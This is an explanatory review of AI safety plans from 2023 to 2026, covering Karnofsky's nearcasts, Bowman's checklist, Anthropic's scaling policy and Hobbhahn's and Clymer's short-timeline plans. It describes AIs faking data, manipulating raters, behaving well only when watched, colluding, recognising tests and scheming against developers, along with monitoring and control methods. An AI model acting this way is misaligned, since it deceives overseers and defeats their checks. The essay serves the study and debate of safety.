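Shlegeris was unsure that this thinking had helped him. He guessed that it had made his research of the previous year perhaps twice as good, but said that doing good science on the insides of neural networks would probably have produced about as much. He could imagine deciding a year later that he had wasted his time. This is weak evidence that nearcasting helps people choose research, especially since it comes from someone who had taken the method seriously.

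He was also uneasy about assuming that the company would handle alignment sensibly. If it didn't, better techniques might go unused, and he might do more good by persuading companies to behave reasonably.

### A story about a careless company

Karnofsky (2023) had already described such a company. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on 13 January, tells a story in which developers test their systems, respond to the problems they find and still lose control. In effect, he restored the naive safety effort that he had removed from Cotra's scenario when he wrote his advice to Magma.

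The Cold Takes story begins with AIs that answer customer-service questions. Some give false information or refuse reasonable requests, so companies train them not to, and the problems become rarer. Later AIs do much of the research on AI. Some fake data to make their algorithms look better, steal money through security holes, or manipulate the people who rate them. The companies train them not to do these things either, and incidents become rarer again, but this time the AIs have learned to misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice.

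Two colleagues then argue about whether to build a model ten times larger. One points to a chart showing that serious incidents have almost vanished. The other replies that more patient and cunning AIs would produce the same chart. If an honest system always leaves a clean record and a careful deceiver does so 90 percent of the time, someone who thought deception 30 percent likely before seeing the chart should still think it about 28 percent likely afterwards.

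Their deeper disagreement is about the burden of proof. The worried colleague thinks the company should show that the risk is low before it continues. The other asks how anyone could show that, and responds to every proposal, from regulation to tighter security to a larger safety budget, by saying that the company needs to stay ahead of competitors. Later, AIs at a bank cooperate to rob it, and a party devoted to AI rights takes over a small country. Many people then demand a halt, but by then AIs have too much influence over the economy.

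Karnofsky wanted the story to help readers picture the danger and thought its details were very unlikely to match the future. It isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it gives a reason to be wary of his own framework, because each company in the story can use inaction risk to excuse the next step.

### The argument that luck might be enough

In March, Karnofsky wrote in *Success without dignity* that he thought humanity would have more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups worried about misaligned AI gained no more size or influence and had no surprising insights. The title plays on the phrase dying "with dignity", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, had used.

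His main reason was that training might go better than Cotra feared. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may already have the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for, and a little reinforcement might be enough to make it act on that concept. The leading models of early 2023 had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, which he considered a favourable mix. He guessed that the mix would get worse as companies rewarded models more for results.

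He also hoped that, with luck, simple measures would work, such as watchdog AIs, heavy adversarial testing and training on a model's internal states. In 2022 he had seen a case for keeping some inspection methods out of training so that AIs would not learn to disguise themselves, but he now suggested that disguise might be too hard for AI of roughly human ability. If companies could align such AI with little effort, aligned systems might greatly outnumber misaligned ones. They could then help to find a lasting solution, demonstrate the danger decisively, or make computer systems very hard to attack.

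Karnofsky considered three objections: that AI may leap far past its supervisors, that even human-level ability may require ambitious goals, and that a few misaligned AIs may do irreparable harm despite being outnumbered. He found each plausible but less than 50 percent likely. The overall risk could still be high. If the three were independent, each just under 50 percent likely and fatal if true, the chance of escaping all of them would be a little over 12 percent. His claim that this chance is more than 10 percent is therefore quite modest.

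He argued that the burden of proof was on people who were sure of doom, since a takeover is a rather specific event. A commenter replied that people who introduce revolutionary technologies have seldom foreseen or managed the consequences, citing social media and the food industry. On this view, escaping one disaster is not enough for a good future, because people also need to get much better at handling technology. The commenter thought this supported moderate pessimism and was not sure the two of them disagreed much.

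Karnofsky wrote that the post was "not meant to make anyone relax". He argued that if the odds are neither hopeless nor comfortable, every bit of extra effort improves them. Lifland and Siegmann had estimated that a large loss of effort would barely change Magma's chances, so the size of this benefit was in dispute.

### From a plan to a playbook

In June, Karnofsky (2023) concluded in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* that AI risk called for a playbook rather than a plan. By a plan he meant what someone needs when failure is nearly certain unless several particular things go right. A playbook is a set of actions that each help a little if they go fairly well and a lot if they go very well, even if people neglect the others. His advice no longer centred on Magma and was now for anyone who wanted to reduce the risk.

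The playbook has four parts.

- Alignment research. Modest progress might make the first human-level systems safe, and one convincing demonstration of a deceptive AI could strengthen the case for regulation.
- Standards and monitoring. Companies might promise, for example, not to deploy or greatly enlarge a model that could copy itself and survive on its own, unless they had strong assurances of security and alignment. Karnofsky expected early standards to be easy to game, but thought they could still change behaviour and give governments something to copy.
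- A successful, careful AI company. It could pay for safety research, set an example for competitors and perhaps win a lead of several months.
- Information security. Even imperfect protection might delay the theft of a powerful model by months.

Karnofsky called helping AI companies the trickiest of these and the one with the greatest potential for harm. He also disclosed that his wife was president and a co-founder of Anthropic and owned significant equity in Anthropic and OpenAI.

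One commenter objected that a careful company speeds up the race, and guessed that Anthropic's existence had already brought transformative AI three to five months closer. Karnofsky answered that releasing a product earlier does not bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. He added that he had been more negative about such companies in mid-2022, but that one more competitor seemed to do much less harm after ChatGPT appeared. He had hoped nearcasting would encourage this sort of revision, where advice changes because the world has changed. But the change also suited his family's interests, and he remained ambivalent.

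### Whether such plans make the risk sound acceptable

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) cited both Karnofsky's nearcasts and Shlegeris's talk. He described the general approach, in which weaker AIs help to align stronger ones, as probably the closest thing to a plausible plan, but he called it "underwhelmingly unambitious" and thought it should be a fallback. His main worry was that it would leave a company unsure whether its AI was safe, so the company would have to either gamble or hold back a system it ought to deploy. He wanted an effort on the scale of the American programme for covid vaccines. OpenAI's Superalignment team, formed later that year, took up the same problem.

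A commenter on Aschenbrenner's post made the harsher charge that the hope of solving alignment is just promising enough to encourage companies to go ahead but does not make them safe. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a similar mechanism, which it calls the "dangerous valley": better alignment can make a system safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but still too dangerous for society, because other people bear much of the harm. The paper is not documented as a reply to Karnofsky.

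Suppose a company would refuse to deploy an AI with a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe but would accept 15 percent. Safety work that lowers the risk to 15 percent then exposes the public to a danger it would not otherwise have faced. But if a rival would have deployed the 50 percent system anyway, and the company can prevent this by deploying first, the same work greatly reduces the danger. The charge that safety work can increase risk is therefore strong when the careless rival is only assumed to exist, and nearcasts start from that assumption.

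Shlegeris came to agree with much of the criticism. When he published the transcript, he wrote that his attitude in the talk now seemed far too relaxed. He estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover if companies followed such a plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, and he called imposing that risk on the world totally unacceptable. He had once thought the danger much greater and often argued with people who still did, so 10 to 20 percent had come to feel low. Conversations with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt and with Beth Barnes, who worked on safety standards for AI companies, changed his mind.

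Shlegeris now wanted companies to treat the plan as a last resort, for use only if society had already failed to coordinate. He thought it plausible that people should aim for a risk of about 1 percent by spreading the automation of research over a decade instead of a year and demanding much better arguments that a system is safe. He published the plan anyway because he expected companies to do something even riskier without it.

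## 2024: lists of measures become staged checklists

In his June 2023 playbook, Karnofsky hoped that AI companies would adopt safety standards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did so in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

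A year later, Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, used the policy to organise a much longer list of measures. *The Checklist*, published on 3 September 2024, gave his best guess at the goals that a real company, Anthropic or a similar developer instead of the fictional Magma, must meet for superhuman AI to turn out well. Bowman drew on discussions among Anthropic's leaders and had permission to share them, but he was not making commitments on the company's behalf, and he expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

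### How the AI Safety Levels work

Under the RSP of that time, Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. A model that crossed a threshold needed stronger safeguards. If Anthropic could not provide them, it would pause further deployment or training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic called its numbered sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Bowman described the levels roughly as follows.

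- ASL-2 was the level of Anthropic's best models in 2024.
- ASL-3 is for the first models whose release carries more than a negligible risk of catastrophe. Its security rules protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without safeguards.
- ASL-4 is for models with nearly human autonomy, or models that people could plausibly misuse to cause a catastrophe. Security must hold against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states.
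- ASL-5 is for broadly superhuman models. Security must withstand the most advanced states even when the theft is a top priority for them.

Test results trigger each level, so the policy applies whenever a capability arrives. Karnofsky had to assume that Magma was about a year from transformative AI, while a company with such a policy can commit to measures without guessing the date. However, the policy depends on tests that detect the threshold in time.

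### What Bowman assumed

Bowman defined transformative AI more narrowly than Karnofsky had, as AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research. He thought that such AI, if possible, would probably arrive in the 2020s, while business, policy and culture were still "not wildly different from today". He also assumed that it could speed up AI research enough to produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. Such systems could pursue large goals for long periods without supervision and do extraordinary damage if a company deployed them carelessly. Controlling them would take real effort, and more as they improved.

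He considered these assumptions plausible enough to plan for, but none of them certain. Karnofsky had taken a similar approach, but he studied an early arrival because it would be so dangerous, while Bowman thought it probable. Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague, commented that he was 98 percent sure such AI was possible but thought it had only about a 35 percent chance of arriving before 2030.

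The checklist resembles the 2022 nearcasts, but that does not establish that they influenced it. Bowman names neither Karnofsky nor Cotra. He wrote that most of his ideas came from outside Anthropic, and that more people and writings had influenced him than he could credit or keep track of. He also recommended "Control-style" tests, a reference to the research programme of Shlegeris's group, and Shlegeris had openly borrowed from Karnofsky. But that borrowing concerned the general plan, so this indirect connection is weak evidence of influence.

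### The three chapters

The first chapter, "Preparation", covers the period before transformative AI and contains 19 of the 25 goals. Bowman's top priority, subject to the safety rules, was perhaps to stay close to the frontier, because he thought safety research depended on access to the best models. Most of the other goals fall into four groups.

- Good enough alignment. The first transformative systems need not be perfectly aligned, because Anthropic would not trust them with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. But the methods must allow a broad release. If a system were safe only as an in-house assistant under heavy expert monitoring, Anthropic could neither share its benefits nor easily stay in business.
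- Safeguards outside the model. These should prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it. Researchers would test them by building small misaligned systems that try to get past them. Some monitors would have to compare many conversations, because a dangerous project may look harmless in each one.
- Evidence. Anthropic needs tests for each level before its models reach that level, forecasts of when risks will appear, and simple demonstrations that would convince people without technical training.
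- Security. Weights are large files that a company can lock away, but a research finding may fit into a few sentences, and employees who leave will remember it.

Bowman's second chapter, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", covers the period when the best models begin to qualify as transformative but people can still roughly follow what they do. These models take over much of the research on aligning their successors. Anthropic must reach ASL-5 security, which might mean cutting some systems off from outside networks. It must also learn to align substantially superhuman AI and test almost every advance automatically, because progress is now too fast to wait. If it is not very confident in its safeguards, it may release a dangerous model only to vetted partners. Bowman also wanted AI tools that help people make better decisions during the upheaval.

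The third chapter, "Life after TAI", begins when the best models are broadly superhuman. It lists no goals, because Bowman thought that by then it would be too late to recover from a major mistake. He wanted Anthropic to help hand the remaining decisions to institutions with democratic legitimacy.

Karnofsky's Magma leaves the first phase only once it has powerful AI that is reliably aligned, whereas Bowman's chapters change when models become more capable, whether or not they are safe. Bowman expected many tasks from the first chapter to be unfinished when the second began.

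Capability is easier to observe than alignment, so Bowman's boundaries are more practical. They are also less reassuring, because a company can enter his second chapter simply by training a larger model, whereas Magma has to solve an alignment problem to enter phase 2. Bowman acknowledged that the division assumes risk rises fairly predictably with capability, and said he took the list of goals more seriously than the chapters.

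### The two lists compared

Most of Karnofsky's technical measures have a counterpart in the checklist.

| Karnofsky's advice to Magma, 2022 | Bowman's checklist, 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reinforcement, so that rewards match what the AI really did | Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work that they cannot easily check alone | Bowman stresses agents that work on complex, open-ended tasks |
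| Adversarial training with staged chances to misbehave | Automated attacks, expert stress tests and new kinds of trap | Karnofsky wanted mainly to train misbehaviour away, Bowman to gather evidence that safeguards hold |
| Testing and threat assessment, including very costly audits | Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and safety cases | A published policy links the results to a pause |
| Reading internal states for signs of dishonesty | Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's parts produce its behaviour | Bowman expects it to supply some of the strongest evidence of safety |
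| Preventing exploits, for example by keeping some systems offline during training | Monitoring of the model, and security for its weights | Karnofsky's measures under this heading restrain the AI, while weight security mostly keeps out thieves |
| AIs that check other AIs | Automated monitoring, and AI researchers in the second chapter | Bowman does not discuss the danger that the AIs might collude |

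Karnofsky told Magma how it might make an AI safe. Bowman's biggest technical change was to spend much of his list on how a company could show outsiders that it had done so. His main instrument was the safety case, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had defined that March as a structured rationale for believing that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The paper distinguished four kinds of argument a developer may make: that its system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

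Bowman thought that nobody could write a fixed list of tests for ASL-4 in advance, so Anthropic should instead commit to making a safety case that meets general criteria. He wanted the company to keep a few draft cases at all times and to rank safety research by how likely each project was to fill a gap in one of them. Shlegeris had similarly ranked projects by how useful they would be to Magma. Models that can recognise a test could make evaluations unreliable, so Bowman also wanted separate cases to show that the evaluations were reliable.

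Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such a case. Its argument about misalignment has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knows about. Anthropic was less confident in its safeguards against a model that was misaligned throughout without anyone knowing, rating their success only "somewhat likely".

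A chain of claims like this gives strong assurance only if the claims fail independently. If a catastrophe requires three arguments to fail, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the risk is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Adding a 2 percent chance that the model is deceiving its testers well enough to defeat all three raises the risk to about 2.1 percent, more than 20 times as much. Anthropic listed as one of the report's limitations that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

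### What Bowman added and left out

Anthropic's RSP is the most important addition. Karnofsky's Magma wants to be careful, but Bowman asked how a policy could restrain a company that doesn't. He proposed the "LeCun Test", named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses fears of an AI catastrophe. A policy passes if another developer could adopt it, put a sceptic in charge of it, and still behave safely, or at least fail in a highly visible way.

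One commenter argued that the 2024 RSP failed this test. If a model crossed a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause and then examine whether the test had been too cautious, and a sceptic could easily conclude that it had. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Here too the company was assessing itself, and it judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

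Bowman wanted someone other than Anthropic's safety teams to judge the case they make. The compliance and stress-testing teams challenge it, and the board decides, with support from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the directors. Commenters pointed out that the board then consisted of two executives, an investor and one other person, though the trust would soon be able to choose a majority. Bowman thought the arrangement needed several widely trusted outside organisations, so respected that avoiding them would look suspicious. He considered their absence the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not directly solve.

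He also advised Anthropic to prepare for a pause of unknown length, because early financial and practical planning could decide whether the company survived it. Karnofsky had assumed that Magma could afford 6 to 24 months, so he had less reason to ask how it would pay for them. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models in 2026 (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 30 November 2026). Its chief executive said that safety and security had to keep up with the pace of development.

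The last major addition is the welfare of AI systems. Bowman wanted a small research programme before transformative AI and a major effort afterwards, because by then it would be hard to rule out that the systems deserved moral concern. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter, worried that Anthropic would sacrifice competitiveness and some safety for short-term welfare gains. Evan Hubinger replied that welfare and safety support each other, since AIs learn from how people treated earlier AIs.

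The checklist has no equivalent of IAIA, Karnofsky's imagined agency that acts against dangerous projects. Governments appear as partners in protecting infrastructure, and later as the institutions that will make the big decisions. Bowman said little about what to do if a rival was less careful. Magma had a lead, whereas the company in the checklist has to work to stay near the frontier. One critic complained that Bowman never showed why staying there was necessary, since researchers could build monitoring systems or draft safety cases with slightly older models. The objection is fair, because the race to the frontier creates some of the danger that the other goals are meant to contain.

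### Greenblatt's objections

Greenblatt's two main criticisms were about security and the end of the plan. He measured security on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, on which SL5 is the highest level. A company at SL4 can resist routine attacks by a state, but not one the state treats as a top priority. To him, Bowman's ASL-4 standard seemed to match SL4.

Greenblatt thought that a company needs SL5 once its AIs make the people who improve AI more than five times as productive, because a thief could then use the stolen model to catch up or overtake. Bowman expected the weights of early transformative AI to be among the most sought-after resources in history, and Greenblatt argued that this called for more than SL5. Greenblatt was willing to accept SL5 at first and something stronger within a year, though he suspected that even this was objectively too risky. He considered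 timely security the most important thing to work on if timelines are short.

Bowman and Greenblatt disagree a little less than it seems, because ASL-5 security is the first goal of Bowman's second chapter. But Bowman would let that chapter begin at ASL-4, and Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research greatly by then. Each month between the start of the chapter and ASL-5 security gives a state a chance to steal the model. Greenblatt conceded that SL5 would be very expensive. For example, cutting a model off from all outside networks is simple in principle, but it would stop the company from selling access.

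Greenblatt also criticized Bowman for never describing an acceptable place to stop. Bowman wanted Anthropic to have "fully, perfectly solved" alignment, or a similar problem such as corrigibility, by the end of the second chapter, after which governments would make most of the large decisions. Greenblatt thought a perfect solution unlikely and pointed out that Bowman had named no research projects that might produce one. Karnofsky had also been wary of talk of "solving" alignment. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog later thought it unlikely that the field would understand alignment well enough in time.

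Greenblatt also feared that governments would take "alignment is solved" as permission to build vastly superhuman AI at once. He proposed instead that developers stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts and delay anything much stronger, perhaps for five years or more. Safeguards would contain these AIs until researchers had ruled out serious misalignment. People would then let the AIs make difficult decisions and give them at least three years to work out what to do next.

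Bowman does not appear to have answered either criticism in the discussion, and the person who reposted his essay had warned that he would be travelling. Others questioned Greenblatt's alternative. When one asked how he would align even human-level AI, Greenblatt admitted that the plan was mostly to have AIs do an enormous amount of research. He added that most realistic proposals left a gap at least that large.

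Another commenter argued that once one company has transformative AI, others probably will soon, and some will be careless, so a careful company may feel forced to build stronger AI to stop them. Greenblatt replied that human-level AIs could help the American government prevent others from building superhuman systems, for example by improving satellite monitoring of data centres. The commenter doubted that the government could do this. Their disagreement repeats Karnofsky's choice between action risk and inaction risk, and depends on whether governments can enforce a halt.

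### What remains of the stages in 2026

Anthropic revised the RSP many times after Bowman's essay, starting a month later. In October 2024 it stopped using "ASL" for models and kept the term for groups of safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to have tests for each level ready before its models reached the level below, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups.

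The tests were also becoming harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said ruling this out depended on increasingly subjective judgements. Later that month, it rewrote the whole policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still ties safeguards to capabilities, but it now uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only to describe Anthropic's current protections. For future models, it replaces the higher levels with a table of four thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new types, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, the table lists what Anthropic will do and what it recommends for the whole industry.

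Anthropic does not promise to follow the second column if it would be acting alone. It explains that if one company paused while others went on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Karnofsky called this inaction risk. Anthropic now commits to delay in two main cases. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong safety argument, or until the lead is gone. If all its serious competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. It would also "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances. The 2022 nearcast assumed that Magma had a lead, whereas Anthropic's first commitment applies only if Anthropic believes it has one.

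GovAI thought it better, on balance, to admit such limits than to retain promises that a company would break. By the LeCun Test, however, the new policy is weaker, because a sceptic in charge could almost always find that the conditions for delay did not apply. The policy may still satisfy Bowman's fallback, that failures should be visible, because Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review any report that covers the most capable models and is heavily redacted. They can publish their disagreement, but the chief executive and another company officer normally make the decision, so the review is much weaker than the outside adjudication Bowman wanted.

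Dated public goals have partly replaced the fixed levels. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to be at least as good at finding ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards by 1 January 2027 as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. It met the goal on 6 October 2026.

Greenblatt's concern about security still applies. Anthropic recommends that a developer at the automated-research threshold be able to argue that even attackers backed by leading states would gain little from stealing its model. Yet it estimates that this would probably take only about SL4. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research and close monitoring of its AI development, but does not guarantee SL4.

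A model could cross that threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI could cross it by doubling the pace of progress. If computing power and better algorithms normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, or 9² = 81 times. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a financial filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic did not think its newest released model came close to replacing its researchers.

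By Anthropic's own account, the stage that Bowman had tied to AI as capable as human staff arrived before such AI did. He had predicted that the second chapter would begin gradually and ambiguously. METR, a non-profit that reviewed the August risk report, calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had already sped up by a factor of 1.97, but most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. Outsiders cannot check the November decision because it rests partly on forecasts that Anthropic has not published.

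## January 2025: two plans for automated AI research within three years

Four months after Bowman's checklist appeared, two safety researchers published plans for a company that might automate AI research within about three years. Marius Hobbhahn published *What's the short timeline plan?* on 2 January 2025. He worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but he gave his own opinion. Joshua Clymer, the first author of *Safety Cases*, published *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* on 29 January.

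Hobbhahn named two earlier attempts at a plan, Karnofsky's list of measures in the 2022 nearcast and Bowman's checklist. He found both insufficient for the stakes, though he doubted that either man had meant to write an extensive plan. He also thought that policies like Anthropic's RSP lacked detail. He imagined a company that fully believed that by 2027 it would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The company would carry out his plan but accept a delay of no more than three months, and he wanted to have the best possible plan ready for it.

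### Hobbhahn's timeline

Hobbhahn built on dates that Daniel Kokotajlo had defended for years.

- 2024: AIs do machine-learning engineering tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. They can manage tasks of two to four hours if researchers work hard to bring out their abilities.
- 2025: With the same effort, AIs do the longer tasks reliably and sometimes produce modest research, good enough for a conference workshop.
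- 2026: They do eight-hour tasks and sometimes produce original research that a leading conference would accept.
- 2027: An AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of ability.
- 2028: Companies run between 10,000 and a million automated researchers, and AI can do nearly every job that consists of knowledge work.
- 2029: Robots have improved so much that AI can do more than 95 percent of the tasks that had economic value in 2024.
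- 2030: Billions of superhuman AIs work in every part of society, including politics and the military.

These were Hobbhahn's median dates, and he thought the AI researcher might come as early as the end of 2025. Unlike Cotra and Karnofsky in 2022, he expected an early arrival.

He gave three reasons. First, progress since GPT-2 had been faster than most people expected, and he saw no strong evidence that larger models were bringing smaller gains. Second, the companies expected similar dates. They have an incentive to exaggerate, but some people who had left them, such as Kokotajlo, still argued for short timelines. Third, he saw no fundamental obstacle. He had once thought there was about a 30 percent chance that models would not make good use of extra computing power while working on an answer, but OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had changed his mind.

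The step from 2027 to 2028 is the most open to doubt, because it requires automated researchers to improve AI software extremely fast. Tamay Besiroglu, another AI researcher, had argued that a shortage of hardware might hold them back, and Hobbhahn accepted that this was possible. But he thought even sceptics should see the need for a plan if they gave his timeline more than a 10 percent chance.

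### What Hobbhahn took for granted

With two or three years left, Hobbhahn did not want planners to count on good fortune, so he made four conservative assumptions.

- Nobody makes a major scientific breakthrough in safety. Methods for reading a model's internal states or supervising its work improve, but none gives enough confidence alone.
- Companies have better versions of the tools of 2024, such as tests, monitoring and basic alignment training.
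- Governments may require outside audits or make some voluntary commitments compulsory, but they sign no major treaty, and the United States and Britain pass no large new law.
- No new paradigm appears. AGI is a Transformer with extra software around it, and its developers train it with a lot of reinforcement learning.

The last assumption updates Karnofsky's premise that present methods will continue. It is less cautious than the others, because a new paradigm could make existing safety tools useless. Hobbhahn partly allowed for this by accepting that small additions to current methods might make a model's reasoning unreadable.

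He also assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing. In his default scenario, one project or a few, almost certainly in the United States, build AGI, and the American government and military help with security. The projects keep their best models from the public and use them largely for safety research, which might compress 100 years of human work into less than one year.

For this to go well, he thought a company must meet at least two requirements. One is to protect its model weights and research secrets, with security of at least SL4 on RAND's scale, by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. If someone steals the weights, or the model copies itself out of the company, nobody can guarantee that the company's safeguards will apply to the copy.

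The other requirement is that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, must not be successfully scheming. Scheming means secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate. A company can meet the requirement even if the AI schemes, as long as the company detects the scheming or prevents it from achieving anything. This is a much lower standard than the value alignment, honesty, corrigibility and legibility that Karnofsky wanted Magma to train for.

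### Two layers of measures

Hobbhahn called his approach throwing the kitchen sink at the problem. He compared it to asking whether a car could at least have brakes before considering airbags or seat belts.

Hobbhahn thought that leaving out any part of the first layer would very likely be catastrophic. The layer starts from the fortunate fact that leading models wrote out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which researchers call a chain of thought. He wanted companies to keep that text readable and faithful, meaning that it gives the model's real reasons for acting. He wanted them to accept twice the running cost for normal uses, and up to five times for high-stakes ones, if that made the reasoning easier to understand. He also wanted less work on designs that reason without words, such as Meta's Coconut.

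If models' reasoning stays readable, a company should rely mainly on closely monitoring that reasoning and the models' actions, especially when they work as agents inside the company. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, the company should rely mainly on control, Redwood Research's method of limiting the harm a model can do on the assumption that it is scheming. In either case, the other method should be the backup.

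The rest of the first layer supports these defences. Hobbhahn wanted researchers to learn when and why models scheme, for example by searching 100 million real responses for signs of it. He also wanted to know whether punishing a model for scheming stops the scheming or only teaches the model to hide it, which is Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem. Companies would need far better tests of what their models can do and tend to do, and strong physical and computer security. He thought a company probably could not implement everything RAND recommends for SL5 within two or three years. It would therefore have to choose which protections to implement, and start early on those that take years to build and may not yet seem necessary.

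The second layer contains four less urgent efforts.

- Better alignment training. Training with human feedback had worked better than Hobbhahn expected in 2020. In some experiments, models had absorbed their trained values so firmly that they schemed to protect them. He wanted training to keep models short-sighted in their goals and easy to correct.
- Fundamental research. He would continue it without relying on it. Researchers might do better to write 100 project proposals for future AIs to carry out.
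- Openness about plans. Companies should explain their plans to their own decision-makers, then to outside experts, then to the public. Employees should know if their leaders accept much more risk than they do.
- A safety-first culture, of a kind that Hobbhahn thought existed only in militaries, if anywhere. Once AIs can do the research, a company might even dismiss its least trustworthy staff and give the others more computing power. He doubted that any company could build such a culture in time, so he also wanted plans that work without one.

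Hobbhahn listed weaknesses in his own plan. It did not say how much risk he expected or how much a company should accept, and it combined measures without evidence that they would fail for different reasons. And a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to make sacrifices to keep reasoning readable. This is a serious problem for the plan because monitoring works much better when people can read the reasoning. One commenter considered readable reasoning the most important item and thought most of the others followed from it.

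Another commenter asked how anyone would know whether a model's written reasoning was faithful. Hobbhahn agreed that common sense was not a good enough guide. He suggested comparing a model's performance with and without the written reasoning, or changing the logic of the text to see whether the answer changed too. He thought people should put much more effort into this question, since many safety strategies depend on it.

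### The debate over Hobbhahn's plan

A commenter, Akash, pointed out that Hobbhahn had left almost everything to the companies and the researchers who can influence them, because he assumed that governments would be too slow. Akash found this plausible but noted that it excludes all the work that might get governments to react in time. A plan centred on governments would include training particular people to explain misalignment to senior officials, preparing blueprints for a national or international AI project and ways to verify regulation, and deciding what the other companies should do if one pulled far ahead.

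Akash had some reason to think this work could succeed. ChatGPT had drawn the American government into AI policy much faster than many people expected, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had quickly led to new security laws. Hobbhahn accepted that there was a gap, replying that he would love to see the idea worked out in detail and suggesting that someone write a similar piece focused mainly on governance. Others wanted to fill the gap with a treaty, or with some way to calm the international tensions that AGI would cause.

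Governments also matter to one of Hobbhahn's own requirements, SL4 security. One commenter argued, as Greenblatt had about Bowman's checklist, that SL4 is too weak, at least for a plan that relies on an American lead. The commenter thought companies probably could not reach SL5 in the time available without heavy government investment or an international project that the most capable states had reason to join rather than steal from. A former Google employee doubted that government protection would improve security, because Google's already seemed better than the government's. Another reader replied that Google's safety framework implied a level below SL3.

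Even perfect security would not stop rivals from catching up on their own. One reader noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1 came out, probably without stealing any weights. At Hobbhahn's rate of 100 years of safety research per calendar year, nine weeks would yield about 17 years of research. That might help a company align its next model, but it would not prevent someone else from deploying a dangerous one.

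Another commenter feared that good ideas about algorithms would leak and that almost anyone could then build powerful AI. A respondent argued that governance would be nearly useless in that case and that planners should mostly ignore the scenario. The commenter was about 80 percent confident in the scenario and did not want to give up on it. The two eventually agreed that a plan for it would look very different, with more effort on technical safety and defences against biological attack.

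Detection has a similar limit. A commenter warned that companies or governments in a race might keep using a model even after plainly catching it scheming. Hobbhahn recognised this danger, listing trustworthy leaders among his hopes and asking companies to agree in advance on what evidence would make them pause, but his plan cannot remove it.

One reader liked the measures but objected to the "doom mentality" around them. This reader thought that if a company kept its AI's reasoning readable and faithful, and monitored it, its first research-accelerating AI would very likely not scheme successfully, even without a second line of defence. Hobbhahn then softened his claim, saying that dropping a measure would clearly exceed the risk humanity should take, not that it would make catastrophe likely. The revised claim is easier to defend, but it depends more on how much risk is acceptable, and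 he gave no figure for that.

Hobbhahn had asked for a prize for the best short-timeline plan, and proposed a panel of about five experts to skim the entries and then score the best ones in detail. In July 2025, a post titled "Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans" linked to his post.

### Clymer's Magma

Clymer revived the name Magma for a responsible developer whose only objective is to minimise the risk that AIs, or people who control them, seize power from democratic governments. Magma pursues it "even if advancing this goal requires dangerous actions". Clymer called the plan a playbook. Unlike a responsible scaling policy, it is not meant to be enforceable or to let a company justify itself to outsiders.

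Clymer's Magma is within a few months of the frontier in early 2025, in a world similar to the real one. It can automate AI research within three years, and software improvements alone might then produce vastly superhuman AI within another year. Magma does not know how hard safety will be. Clymer thought an immediate shutdown was most promising if safety is very hard, so this uncertainty counts against choosing one.

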